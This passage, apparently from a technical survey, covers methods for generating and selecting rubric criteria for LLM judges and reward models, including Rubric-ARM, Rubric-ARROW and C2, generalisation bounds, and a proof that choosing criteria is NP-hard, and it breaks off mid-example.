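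CDRRM was tested with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. The same untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4 percent on three benchmarks with no rubric, 79.0 percent with rubrics from a rubric-writing model trained on one-step examples, and 85.8 percent with CDRRM's rubrics. Training the judge as well, on 3,000 further examples, added only 1.2 points. Increasing the rubric-writing model's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the score only from 85.6 to 86.0 percent.

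Part of the gain may depend on what the rubric writer is given. In CDRRM's training objective, the writer gets the prompt and both answers, but not the label. In one published example, the prompt asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language. The preferred answer is short and complete, while the other is longer but stops mid-sentence. Both met the one-step rubric's criteria, such as mentioning Node.js, and the judge chose the longer one for its structure. CDRRM's rubric required a complete answer with a clear conclusion about JavaScript's dual role, and the judge chose correctly. A writer given only the prompt would be unlikely to include the requirement that the answer be complete. If the writer also reads both answers at test time, it does much of the comparison before the judge begins.

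In the example, the judge also gets one criterion wrong, although its overall choice matches the label. It found that the longer answer lacked a conclusion, but that answer's last paragraph begins with "In summary" and covers both roles. The shorter answer has no separate conclusion. A label-consistency check would still pass this rubric because it examines only the overall choice, not the verdict on each criterion.

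### Training the writer and the judge together

Rubric-RM's writer learned to imitate stored rubrics. Xu and colleagues instead reward a writer when its rubric leads to a correct judgment. Their system, Rubric-ARM, has a writer π_r with parameters θ_r and a judge π_j with parameters θ_j, and it trains both toward one objective:

$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o = o^*]\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}, r)$$

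The writer takes the prompt x and produces a rubric r. The judge takes the prompt, both answers and the rubric, and outputs an overall preference o. The indicator equals 1 if o matches the label o* and 0 otherwise, so the objective is the expected share of labels that the judge matches. In effect, Xu and colleagues use the label-consistency check as a reward instead of a filter.

Because the writer isn't shown the answers, it can't tailor a criterion to an accidental difference between them. If it required every walking tour to include a river, it would gain reward on some pairs and lose it on others. It can still learn a bias that holds across the dataset. If longer answers usually won, a criterion such as "The answer is thorough" would earn rewards even on prompts that call for a brief reply.

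Training begins with a supervised stage, then alternates between updating the judge and updating the rubric writer. While the judge learns, the writer stays fixed, and the judge reuses one stored rubric per prompt for several updates. While the writer learns, the judge stays fixed and gives each sampled rubric a reward of 1 or 0. Both phases use GRPO and draw on the general-domain part of OpenRubrics, with a separate portion for each round. If both models changed at once, the judge would learn from shifting rubrics, and the writer's rewards would come from a judge whose behaviour was also shifting.

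Xu and colleagues update the judge first in each round, and they justify this by comparing the noise in the two kinds of update. Let p be the probability that the judge is right when it uses a given rubric. Let u_j and u_r be the directions in which the judge's and the writer's parameters would move to make a sampled output more likely. The variances of the updates are

$$\text{judge: } p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2 \qquad\quad \text{writer: } \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p\,u_r\big)$$

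The factor p(1−p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward. It equals 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right nine times in ten, so a better judge gives the writer less noisy feedback. The writer's updates have a second noise term, because different rubrics lead to different success rates and push its parameters in different directions. The judge's updates don't have this term while the rubric stays fixed. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates are noisier if u_r isn't too far below u_j. They consider that condition plausible because the two models write texts of similar length.

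The proof is about noise rather than final accuracy, so the argument for the order also relies on an experiment. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the ten tests that Liu, Xu and colleagues used. When the writer went first, the average fell to 72.4. Most of the drop came from the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The reversed order did better on four of the ten tests. Removing a small reward for addressing every criterion produced much the same pattern, with 25.6 on that part and 72.6 overall, so the average depends heavily on one unstable score.

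The difference between the 74.8 and Rubric-RM's 70.1 measures the benefit of reinforcement learning over imitation, since both systems use the same base model and similar data. The main comparison doesn't include a judge trained with the same reinforcement learning but without rubrics, so it can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the extra training.

Rubric-ARM compares two answers at a time, which is awkward when a policy produces many answers to each prompt. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that scores one answer at a time. For each criterion, the score is the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", so it lies between −1 and 1. The answer's reward is a weighted average of these scores.

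A preference label shows which answer should score higher, but not what either score should be. Jiang, Dong and colleagues therefore have the judge evaluate each answer n times. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score exceeds the other answer's average, and an evaluation of the other answer earns one if its score falls below the preferred answer's average. If the true scores differ by Δ and each evaluation has normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the expected reward is

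$$J_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When Δ equals σ, a comparison of two single evaluations comes out right about 76 percent of the time. Averaging four evaluations raises this to 81 percent, and no amount of averaging raises it above 84.

In the writer's phase, which is simpler, each rubric earns 1 if the fixed judge scores the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for length and repetition. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that this stage needs only preference pairs, although the supervised stage before it used verdicts from GPT-5-mini.

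| System | How the judge works | Average on ten tests | With a vote of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | compares two answers | 64.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1-Mini rubrics | compares two answers | 71.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1-Mini rubrics | scores one answer | 42.1 | – |
| Rubric-RM | compares two answers | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | compares two answers | 74.8 | 76.2 |
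| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | scores one answer | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric-ARROW | scores one answer | 73.1 | 75.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised Rubric-ARROW's score by 3.8 points, and removing the length penalty lowered it by 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report the best average among the open models in their comparison, but they left out Rubric-ARM, which scored higher on the same tests. Gemini's score of 42.1 is lower than guessing would give on most of these tests, probably because separate scores often tie and a tie counts as an error.

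Jiang and colleagues measured how well probabilities break ties, using pairs from two tests of instruction following. On 488 InfoBench pairs, the judge got 312 right, 36 wrong and 140 tied with true-or-false verdicts, and 408 right with probabilities. On 444 IFBench pairs, probabilities raised the number right from 255 to 315. As a control, the researchers replaced the probabilities with random ones, but this also overturned many correct decisions. A fairer control would toss a coin only on the tied pairs. That would get about 382 right on InfoBench and 312 or 313 on IFBench, so on IFBench the judge's probabilities were barely better than coin tosses at breaking ties.

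The trained judge also worked as a reward. After GRPO with Rubric-ARROW, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 65.4 on tests of instruction following and preference, up from 56.1 before training. With Skywork, a scalar reward model, the policy averaged 63.0.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW use whatever rubric the writer produces. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first measured how much harm a bad rubric can do. They trained judges from two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, on 5,000 preference pairs. They then tested the judges on the hard part of RM-Bench, with and without rubrics written by the untrained base models. Most rubrics barely changed the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, but for Tulu3, harmful changes clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

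GPT-5 then graded five rubrics per pair, and 300 pairs with at least one good and one bad rubric were kept. Without a rubric, the Tulu3 judge was right on 50.3 percent of pairs. Good rubrics raised this to 58.5 percent and bad ones lowered it to 39.6 percent. Qwen3 was right on 61.0 percent without a rubric, 74.7 percent with good rubrics and 49.3 percent with bad ones. Some of this difference follows from the design, because GPT-5 graded rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one. Still, the low scores show that a bad rubric can make a judge choose the wrong answer in pairs it would otherwise have judged correctly.

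C2 uses this effect to produce training data. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. A program computes the judge's margin m(r), the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, under each rubric r, and also the margin m_∅ without any rubric. Rubrics then fall into two groups:

$$\text{helpful: } m(r) > \max(0,\, m_\varnothing) \qquad\quad \text{misleading: } m(r) < \min(0,\, m_\varnothing)$$

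C2 counts a rubric as helpful only if the judge chooses the right answer with it, and by a larger margin than without it. Suppose the margin is 0.5 without a rubric and 0.3 with one. The label-consistency check would keep the rubric because the judge still picks the right answer, but C2 wouldn't count it as helpful because the margin fell. This fixes the problem of rubrics that pass only because the judge was already right, but irrelevant differences are still a problem because the program measures each rubric on one pair and keeps the most extreme of 16.

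Kawabata and Sugawara train the writer to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair over the most misleading one. They train the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it decides. At test time, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it compares the answers without one.

| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
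| Same judge, rubrics from its own base model | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Same judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |

Self-written rubrics lowered Tulu3's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.9. The judge was the same with and without them, so this comparison isolates the rubrics' effect. C2 improved on the rubric-free judge by 3.3 and 3.8 points using the same 5,000 preference pairs. This is better evidence for rubrics than a comparison between differently trained systems, although C2's judge also learned to assess rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara report that C2 lets an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy it gets with rubrics from a model four times as large. This holds for Qwen3, but Tulu3 scored 12.1 points higher with the larger model's rubrics than with C2, so a weak rubric writer seems to lack something it can't learn from its own attempts.

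### From search to a learned guess

Inverse Constitutional AI searches for criteria explicitly by proposing candidates, testing them against labels and keeping the best. Repeating such a search for every prompt would take a lot of computation. For comparison, C2 builds its training data by testing 16 rubrics on each of 5,000 pairs, which takes 80,000 judgments, plus 5,000 without a rubric. A new prompt also has no label to test candidates against.

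A trained rubric writer does this searching during training. It tries rubrics on prompts with known labels and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that succeed. After that, it can quickly write a rubric for a new prompt in one attempt. Xu and colleagues describe their writer as amortised, a term from statistics for a model that learns to guess the answers to many similar problems instead of solving each one separately. Rubric-ARM took 33.5 seconds to write rubrics and compare answers for 100 prompts, while Rubric-RM, whose rubrics are longer, took 105 seconds.

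A rubric writer guesses which criteria suit a prompt, with no guarantee that the guess is good. A developer can measure the writer's average accuracy on a benchmark, but can't tell how far its rubric for one new prompt falls short of the best available. The risk grows when the prompt is unlike the training data. On a creative-writing test outside the training data of all the systems compared, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 and Rubric-RM scored 60.3, not far above the 50 expected from choosing between two answers at random. C2's judge can reject a rubric that looks misleading, but that decision is also a learned guess.

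Reinforcement learning also takes more compute when the rubric writer reads the answers. A rubric based only on the prompt can be used to score every answer in a training group, but a writer that needs to see two answers first could have to produce a separate rubric for each pair in the group.

Training a rubric writer doesn't show which criteria matter, either. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW reward the rubric as a whole, so a criterion that had no effect on the comparison gets as much credit as the one that decided it. Rubric-ARROW's length penalty encourages shorter rubrics but doesn't identify which criteria to remove. A developer still has to compare subsets of the criteria to find that out.

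## The selection problem and its three costs

To compare subsets of criteria, a developer needs a measure of how good a subset is. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which uses criteria to judge and train image generators, defines the best rubric as the one that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Let V be the space of all possible criteria. The data are N preference pairs, where pair i has the prompt x_i, the preferred answer y_i⁺ and the other answer y_i⁻. The ideal rubric is then

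$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \subset V,\ R\ \text{finite}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i^+ \succ y_i^- \mid x_i, R)$$

P is the probability that a judge gives to the preferred answer after reading the rubric R. A pair contributes 0 to the sum if P is 1, −0.69 if P is 0.5, and less than −0.69 if P is below 0.5. The sum is a log-likelihood, which developers also maximise when they train a scalar reward model, though they do so by adjusting a network's weights instead of the rubric's text.

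The best rubric depends on the judge. The paper assumes an ideal judge, but real judges differ. For example, GPT-4o's principles failed to help GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Since nobody can search all of V, the paper replaces the ideal objective with a simpler one:

$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_{R \subset C}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(x_i, y_i^+, y_i^-, R) = y_i^+\big]$$

C is a finite pool of candidate criteria, J is the judge's choice between the two answers, and the indicator equals 1 when that choice matches the label. The new objective is the number of pairs the judge gets right instead of a sum of log probabilities, and the criteria must come from the pool.

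### Counting correct pairs

Counting ignores the judge's confidence. Suppose that with rubric X, the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.99 on eight of ten pairs and 0.4 on the other two. With rubric Y, it gives 0.51 on all ten. The log-likelihood is −1.9 for X and −6.7 for Y, so the ideal objective favours X. The count favours Y by ten to eight, although a tiny change in the judge could reverse any of its decisions with Y.

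The count does have practical advantages. It requires only the judge's choice, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. It is also less sensitive to bad labels. If the judge gives a probability of 0.001 to an answer that someone marked as better by mistake, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9, about as much as for ten pairs on which the judge is undecided, while the count falls by only one.

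However, the count gives little guidance during a search. A criterion that raises the judge's probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.45 is probably useful, but it leaves the count unchanged. Many rubrics also get the same score, because 70 pairs allow only 71 different counts.

### Choosing from a pool

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* fills its pool using a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. For each labelled pair, the model proposes five candidates that explain why one image won. Each candidate must pass the label-consistency check on the same pair. The model rewrites candidates that fail, up to a fixed number of times, and the program discards any that still fail. Seventy pairs would give at most 350 candidates.

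No selection method can pick a criterion that isn't in the pool. If the model never generates a criterion about rest stops for elderly walkers, the final rubric won't include one. The size of this loss is unknown, because measuring it would require knowing the best rubric in V. The paper puts an "approximately equal" sign between the two objectives but doesn't bound the difference between them.

It doesn't solve the simpler problem either, because it uses a language model to merge the verified candidates into one organised rubric instead of testing subsets of the pool. The merged rubric can contain wording that appears in no candidate, so it may not be a subset of the pool. On four image benchmarks, rubrics raised three judges' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The largest gain was on an image-editing test, where Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 59.2 to 65.5 percent.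 These gains are relative to the same judges without a rubric, so they don't show how close the merged rubric comes to the best available subset.

### How many criteria there are

A criterion is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could list all criteria from shortest to longest. V is therefore countable, and it is infinite because any criterion can be extended.

A limit on length makes V finite but still far too large to search. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied text prompts for image classifiers in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*. They counted the possible prompts as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt length. Their vocabulary of 49,408 tokens (words or fragments of words) allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, most of them gibberish.

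Many differently worded criteria have the same effect on a given dataset. On each pair, a criterion is right, wrong or tied. With yes-or-no verdicts and additive aggregation, a developer can replace a criterion with another that has the same result on every pair, keeping the same weight, without changing any comparison. N pairs therefore allow at most 3^N distinguishable criteria, which is 9 for two pairs and about 2.5 × 10^33 for 70.

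This limit applies only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. In the reward formula of *Grad2Reward* (2026), the verdict is sampled from the judge's output probabilities, so a criterion could have a different pattern of verdicts on each run. A developer can avoid this by storing one set of verdicts and reusing it. Set-conditioned judging has no such limit on the number of distinguishable criteria, because two criteria with identical results on their own may influence the judge differently when it reads them alongside others.

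Knowing which pattern of verdicts would be useful doesn't help much in finding a criterion that produces it. Suppose a rubric fails on twelve of the 70 pairs, and the developer wants a criterion that is right on those twelve and tied on the rest. The only sure way to learn which verdicts a text produces is to run the judge on it. Testing texts from shortest to longest would eventually find a suitable criterion if one existed, but would never end if none did. Limiting texts to 20 tokens would make the search finite, but still too long for any computer to finish. In practice, developers rely on a language model's guesses, with no guarantee that any will work.

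The ideal objective also has a flaw, because a criterion can fit all 70 pairs and still be useless for any new prompt. For example, V includes the criterion "The answer opens with one of the following 70 sentences", followed by the first sentence of every preferred answer. A careful judge using this criterion would get every pair right, provided the other answers open differently. Restricting the choice to a pool can therefore help if the pool excludes such criteria. The OpenRubrics instructions do this by banning specific names and facts.

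### Judge calls and search

Once there is a pool, the number of possible rubrics is finite. A developer who wants 5 criteria from a pool of 60 can choose among

$$\binom{60}{5} = \frac{60 \cdot 59 \cdot 58 \cdot 57 \cdot 56}{5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1} = 5{,}461{,}512$$

subsets. With set-conditioned judging, testing all of them on 70 pairs takes 382,305,840 calls, which at ten calls per second would last more than fourteen months.

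Under additive aggregation, the judge applies each of the 60 criteria to each of the 70 pairs once, which takes 4,200 calls, or seven minutes at the same speed. If the judge sees one answer at a time, this takes 8,400 calls. Scoring every subset from the stored verdicts then takes about two billion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

During training, the advantage shifts to the set-conditioned judge because it needs fewer calls. Suppose a policy generates 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, figures similar to those of Gunjal and colleagues. With a rubric of five criteria, separate verdicts require five calls per answer, or 1.6 million in total. A set-conditioned judge that rates single answers requires one call per answer, or 320,000 in total, although each call has a longer input.

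| Number of judge calls | Separate verdicts | Set-conditioned judging |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every choice of 5 criteria from 60 on 70 pairs | 4,200 | 382,305,840 |
| Scoring 320,000 training answers with the chosen rubric | 1,600,000 | 320,000 |

When each criterion is judged separately, adding one to the rubric adds 320,000 calls to the training run, far more than the whole selection took. This is a reason to limit the size of the rubric, although the ideal objective doesn't include such a limit. Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of calls by not applying the full rubric to every group of answers. After some verdicts are in, their method estimates how informative each remaining criterion would be for that group and uses the estimates to decide which to judge next.

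A developer with a set-conditioned judge can also avoid testing every subset by finding the best single criterion, then the best one to add to it, and so on up to five. This tests 290 rubrics and takes 20,300 calls, but it can miss five criteria that work well only in combination. Akinwande and colleagues built their image prompts the same way, one token at a time, because the number of full prompts grows exponentially with length.

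Stored verdicts don't solve the search problem for large pools. Judging 70 pairs on each of 1,000 criteria takes only 70,000 verdicts, but a pool of that size contains about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets of ten. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would take more than eight million years to check them all.

A large number of subsets doesn't prove that finding the best one is hard. There are more than 10^157 ways to order 100 numbers, and a computer sorts them almost instantly without trying them all. Ruling out a similar shortcut for choosing criteria would require a proof of NP-hardness.

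### How many pairs a reliable choice needs

Even with unlimited computing power, a developer can only measure accuracy on the available pairs. Some rubrics will do well on those pairs by luck, and a search over millions of rubrics is likely to find one. If the results of all 5,461,512 rubrics on 70 pairs were independent coin tosses, the best rubric would probably get about 56 right, or 80 percent. Real rubrics share criteria, so their results aren't independent, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

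A rubric's true accuracy is the accuracy it would achieve on an endless supply of similar pairs. For a single rubric chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far luck is likely to raise the measured accuracy above the true one. If the N pairs are independent draws from the same source, the probability that the rubric's accuracy on them exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2Nt²).

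If there are M rubrics to choose from, any of them might have been lucky. The probability that at least one exceeds its true accuracy by t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, M·e^(−2Nt²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, no rubric's accuracy on the N pairs exceeds its true accuracy by more than t. This bound holds for all M rubrics at once, so it holds for whichever one the search picks. Akinwande and colleagues use the same formula for prompts. The table gives t in percentage points at 95 percent confidence, for rubrics whose criteria have equal weights.

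| Pairs | One rubric, fixed in advance | Best 5 of 60 criteria | Best 10 of 1,000 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 36 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

With 1,000 candidates and 70 pairs, the formula guarantees a true accuracy of only 36 percent for a rubric of ten criteria, even if the rubric gets every pair right. Such a bound is called vacuous because guessing would do better. With 5,000 pairs, a rubric that gets 85 percent right has a guaranteed accuracy of at least 77.5 percent.

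The gap depends on the logarithm of M, so it grows slowly as the number of rubrics increases. The last column has nearly 5 × 10^16 times as many rubrics as the one before it, but its gap is less than twice as large. The gap also shrinks slowly as pairs are added, since halving it takes four times as many pairs.

The pairs also have to be independent. Four ranked answers to one prompt make six pairs, but those pairs share a prompt and reuse the same answers, so they provide less evidence than six pairs from six prompts. Using the total number of pairs in the formula can therefore greatly overstate how much evidence such a dataset contains.

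### When the same pairs supply the criteria

The bound also fails if the developer wrote the candidate criteria after looking at the pairs used to test them. The union bound adds up the chance of a lucky result for every rubric the search could have returned. With different pairs, the developer would have written different criteria, so counting only the 1,000 in the pool leaves out most of the possibilities. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a more general version of the bound, which assigns each option a prior weight and requires that the weights not depend on the data.

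The error can be large. Suppose the pool contains only the criterion that lists 70 opening sentences. This criterion would tie on almost all new pairs, yet the formula seems to guarantee at least 85 percent accuracy on them, because M is 1 and accuracy on the 70 pairs is 100 percent. The formula gives a false result because someone copied the criterion from the test data.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* proposes applying the label-consistency check and then selecting criteria on the same data. Any method that does this has a milder form of the same problem, because each candidate starts with one pair it is guaranteed to judge correctly.

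The simplest remedy is to write the criteria using one group of pairs and choose among them using a second. The pool of criteria is then fixed before the developer looks at the second group, so the bound applies with N equal to that group's size. A developer can also keep a third group for a single test of the chosen rubric. With 70 fresh pairs, the gap for that test is 15 points however many rubrics the search considered, because it tests only one. The developer can't use this test to choose the rubric, and testing more rubrics on the same pairs weakens the guarantee each time.

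### Counting texts by their probability

A developer who can't spare any pairs can instead count every possible rubric up to a given length. That number doesn't depend on the data, so the bound holds again, but it is much weaker. For ten criteria of 20 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 49,408, ln M is about 2,160. The gap is then 47 points with 5,000 pairs and more than 100 points with 70.

This count treats gibberish and sensible criteria alike. Akinwande and colleagues improve on it by giving each text R a prior probability P(R), computed by a language model that hasn't seen the data. This replaces ln M in the formula with ln(1/P(R)) and changes a few small terms. The two logarithms are equal when all M texts are equally likely. If a language model gave each of the 200 tokens a probability of one in eight on average, the gap with 5,000 pairs would fall from 47 to about 20 points. Bounds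 of this kind are called PAC-Bayes bounds.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the approach with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used prompts that other researchers had written by hand. The error was 24.3 percent on the training images and 25.6 percent on new ones. Weighting all prompts equally gave an upper bound of 44.8 percent on the error, and using the language-model prior lowered the bound to 31.9 percent.

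They also ran the search with only 20 training images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The resulting prompts had an error of 2 percent on the training images and 13.8 percent on new ones. The equal count gave a bound of 167.5 percent, and the language-model prior gave 63.4 percent. The prompts had overfit the small sample, but their error on new images was still far below both bounds. A rubric chosen on 70 pairs may likewise work well even though no useful guarantee exists.

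In another experiment, the researchers replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Accuracy fell on both training and test images, which suggests that short prompts have limited capacity to memorise noise. The same may be true of rubrics, which are also short texts that guide a model with fixed weights. But the result comes from image classifiers, and a criterion long enough to quote 70 answers has plenty of capacity to memorise noise.

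These bounds assume that the model guided by the text was not previously trained on the training examples. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't confirm this for CLIP, whose training data aren't public. The same doubt applies to a judge model that may have been trained on a public preference dataset. If the judge memorized which answers won, a very short rubric might appear to explain labels that the judge is reproducing from its training data.

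Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, looked for a useful bound with only 150 to 300 examples. They report that earlier versions are vacuous below about 1,000. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash decide whether online comments were hate speech. Before computing a prompt's probability, they gave the language model a sentence describing the task, which made sensible prompts more likely. For the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", this lowered the error bound from 82 to 64 percent, adjusted to 160 examples.

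A search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had the lowest bound, 46.8 percent at 90 percent confidence, and an error of 11.2 percent on new comments. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. It had the lowest error on the training comments, 8.7 percent, but its error on new comments was 14.1 percent and its bound was 163 percent. This pattern fits the idea that unusual, detailed texts are more likely to overfit the sample, although the differences in error on new comments were within the margin of uncertainty.

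Madras and colleagues also prove a version in which the developer can tune the introductory text on data, as long as they measure the error on different examples. Akinwande and colleagues mention the criticism that such bounds work much like a test on held-out data and so explain little about why a prompt generalises. For a developer choosing criteria, this matters less than the number of pairs, since some must go toward making good criteria more probable in advance and enough must remain to measure accuracy.

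## What is proved about the difficulty of choosing

Papers on rubrics often say that exact selection is too hard and use an approximate method instead, but they seldom prove the claim. Auto-Rubric, for example, looks for a subset of criteria whose embeddings are as varied as possible. The first version of the paper called this selection NP-hard without a proof alongside. The later version, *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), calls the search for the ideal rubric intractable because the space of criteria is "discrete and combinatorially large". But the size of the space alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, as the sorting example showed.

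Papers in neighbouring fields make similar claims. *GRACE* (Tang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes choosing a small set of training examples for a language model as NP-hard, and uses a greedy algorithm instead. The closest published theorem may be in *Eliciting Worker Preference for Task Completion* (Esfandiari, Basu Roy and Amer-Yahia, 2018), which predicts whether a crowdworker will complete a task from a weighted sum of factors such as payment and duration. The paper reports a proof that it is NP-hard to find the k factors whose removal most improves the predictions. However, its aim was to decide which factors to ask the worker about, not which to keep.

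As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof that choosing a rubric from preference pairs is NP-hard. Each step of the derivation below is standard, but the derivation itself does not come from the literature on rubrics.

### A reduction from maximum coverage

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, but nobody has proved it.

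One can show that a new problem is NP-hard by rewriting a known NP-hard problem as a case of it. Any fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one too. Maximum coverage is a suitable starting point. Its input is a list of elements, a collection of sets of those elements, and a number k. The task is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible.

To rewrite this as a rubric problem, turn each element into a preference pair and each set into a criterion. The criterion is right on the pairs in its set and tied on all the others. Every criterion has the same weight, and the rubric may contain k of them. Since no criterion is ever wrong, additive aggregation ranks a pair correctly if at least one chosen criterion is right on it. If all the chosen criteria tie, the two answers get equal scores and the pair doesn't count. The number of correct pairs is therefore

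$$f(R) = \Big|\bigcup_{c \in R} P(c)\Big|$$

where P(c) is the set of pairs on which criterion c is right. This is exactly the number of elements that the chosen sets cover. Filling in the table of verdicts takes one entry per criterion and pair, so the rewriting is fast. A polynomial-time method that always found the best rubric would therefore solve maximum coverage, which makes rubric selection NP-hard.

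The proof assumes that the developer already has every verdict, so the difficulty doesn't come from running the judge. Letting the developer choose the weights doesn't help, because two answers that tie on every criterion in the rubric get equal scores under any weights.

### What greedy selection guarantees

Greedy selection is the one-at-a-time search described earlier, which always adds the criterion that gains the most pairs. Suppose there are six pairs and the developer can choose two of these criteria:

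| Criterion | Right on pairs | Tied on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 5 |

Greedy selection takes A first because it gets four pairs right. Adding B then gains only pair 5, and adding C instead gains only pair 6, so the final rubric gets five pairs right. The best rubric is B and C, which together get all six right, even though each gets fewer right than A on its own.

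Greedy selection can't do arbitrarily worse than the best selection in problems like this one, because f is submodular, meaning that adding a criterion to a rubric never helps more than adding it to a smaller rubric contained in it. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which is about choosing arguments for deliberative polls, proves this for coverage in one line. A new item contributes only the elements that the items already chosen have missed, and the larger selection has missed no more of these than the smaller one.

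Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) used this property to prove a guarantee. Let OPT be the number of pairs that the best k criteria get right, and s the number that greedy selection has right so far. Adding all k of the best criteria to the greedy rubric would gain at least OPT − s pairs. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from these criteria add up to at least as much, so at least one of them would gain (OPT − s)/k. Greedy selection adds a criterion at least that good. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps

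$$f(R_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right) \text{OPT} \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \text{OPT}$$

Greedy selection guarantees at least 75 percent of the optimum for two criteria, 67.2 percent for five and 65.1 percent for ten. The guarantee falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, as the number of criteria grows. In the example, greedy selection got five pairs out of a possible six, which is better than its guarantee.

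Feige (1998) proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best count for maximum coverage. The same limit applies to choosing rubric criteria, because the reduction from maximum coverage preserves the count exactly. A polynomial-time method that always reached 70 percent of the best count for rubrics of any size would do the same for maximum coverage.

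This guarantee is weak for preference data. If the best five criteria get 60 of 70 pairs right, greedy selection is only guaranteed to get at least 41 right. The gap narrows if a coin toss settles each tied pair, because the greedy rubric would then average 55.5 correct pairs and the best rubric 65.

A developer can often get a better guarantee for a particular table. After greedy selection stops, the optimum can't exceed the current number of correct pairs plus the k largest gains still available from adding single criteria. In the example, A and B get five pairs right and C would add one more, so no two criteria could get more than six. This calculation takes almost no time and can show that a greedy rubric is already close to the best.

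### When criteria are sometimes wrong

The coverage problem is unusually simple because its criteria are never wrong. Clifford, Amir and colleagues collected verdicts on real preference data in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), using criteria generated with Inverse Constitutional AI and an improved version of it. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, the selected criteria applied to an average of 14.8 percent of the training pairs and were right on an average of 74.8 percent of those. So real verdict tables have many ties, like the coverage problem, but also many wrong verdicts.

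Diminishing returns can fail when some verdicts are wrong. In the walking-tour example, the criterion about opening times favours the worse answer. Adding the criterion about places to sit only produces a tie, which gains nothing. Adding the criterion about stairs as well gives two right verdicts against one wrong one, so the rubric ranks the pair correctly. If the criterion about stairs had been added to the one about opening times alone, it would have gained nothing. Its value has increased as the rubric has grown, so the function isn't submodular and the guarantee no longer applies.

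Greedy selection can then do worse than the guarantee would allow, even with criteria that look reasonable. Suppose the developer again chooses two criteria, this time using nine pairs:

| Criterion | Right on pairs | Wrong on pairs | Tied on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | none |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| F | 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 |

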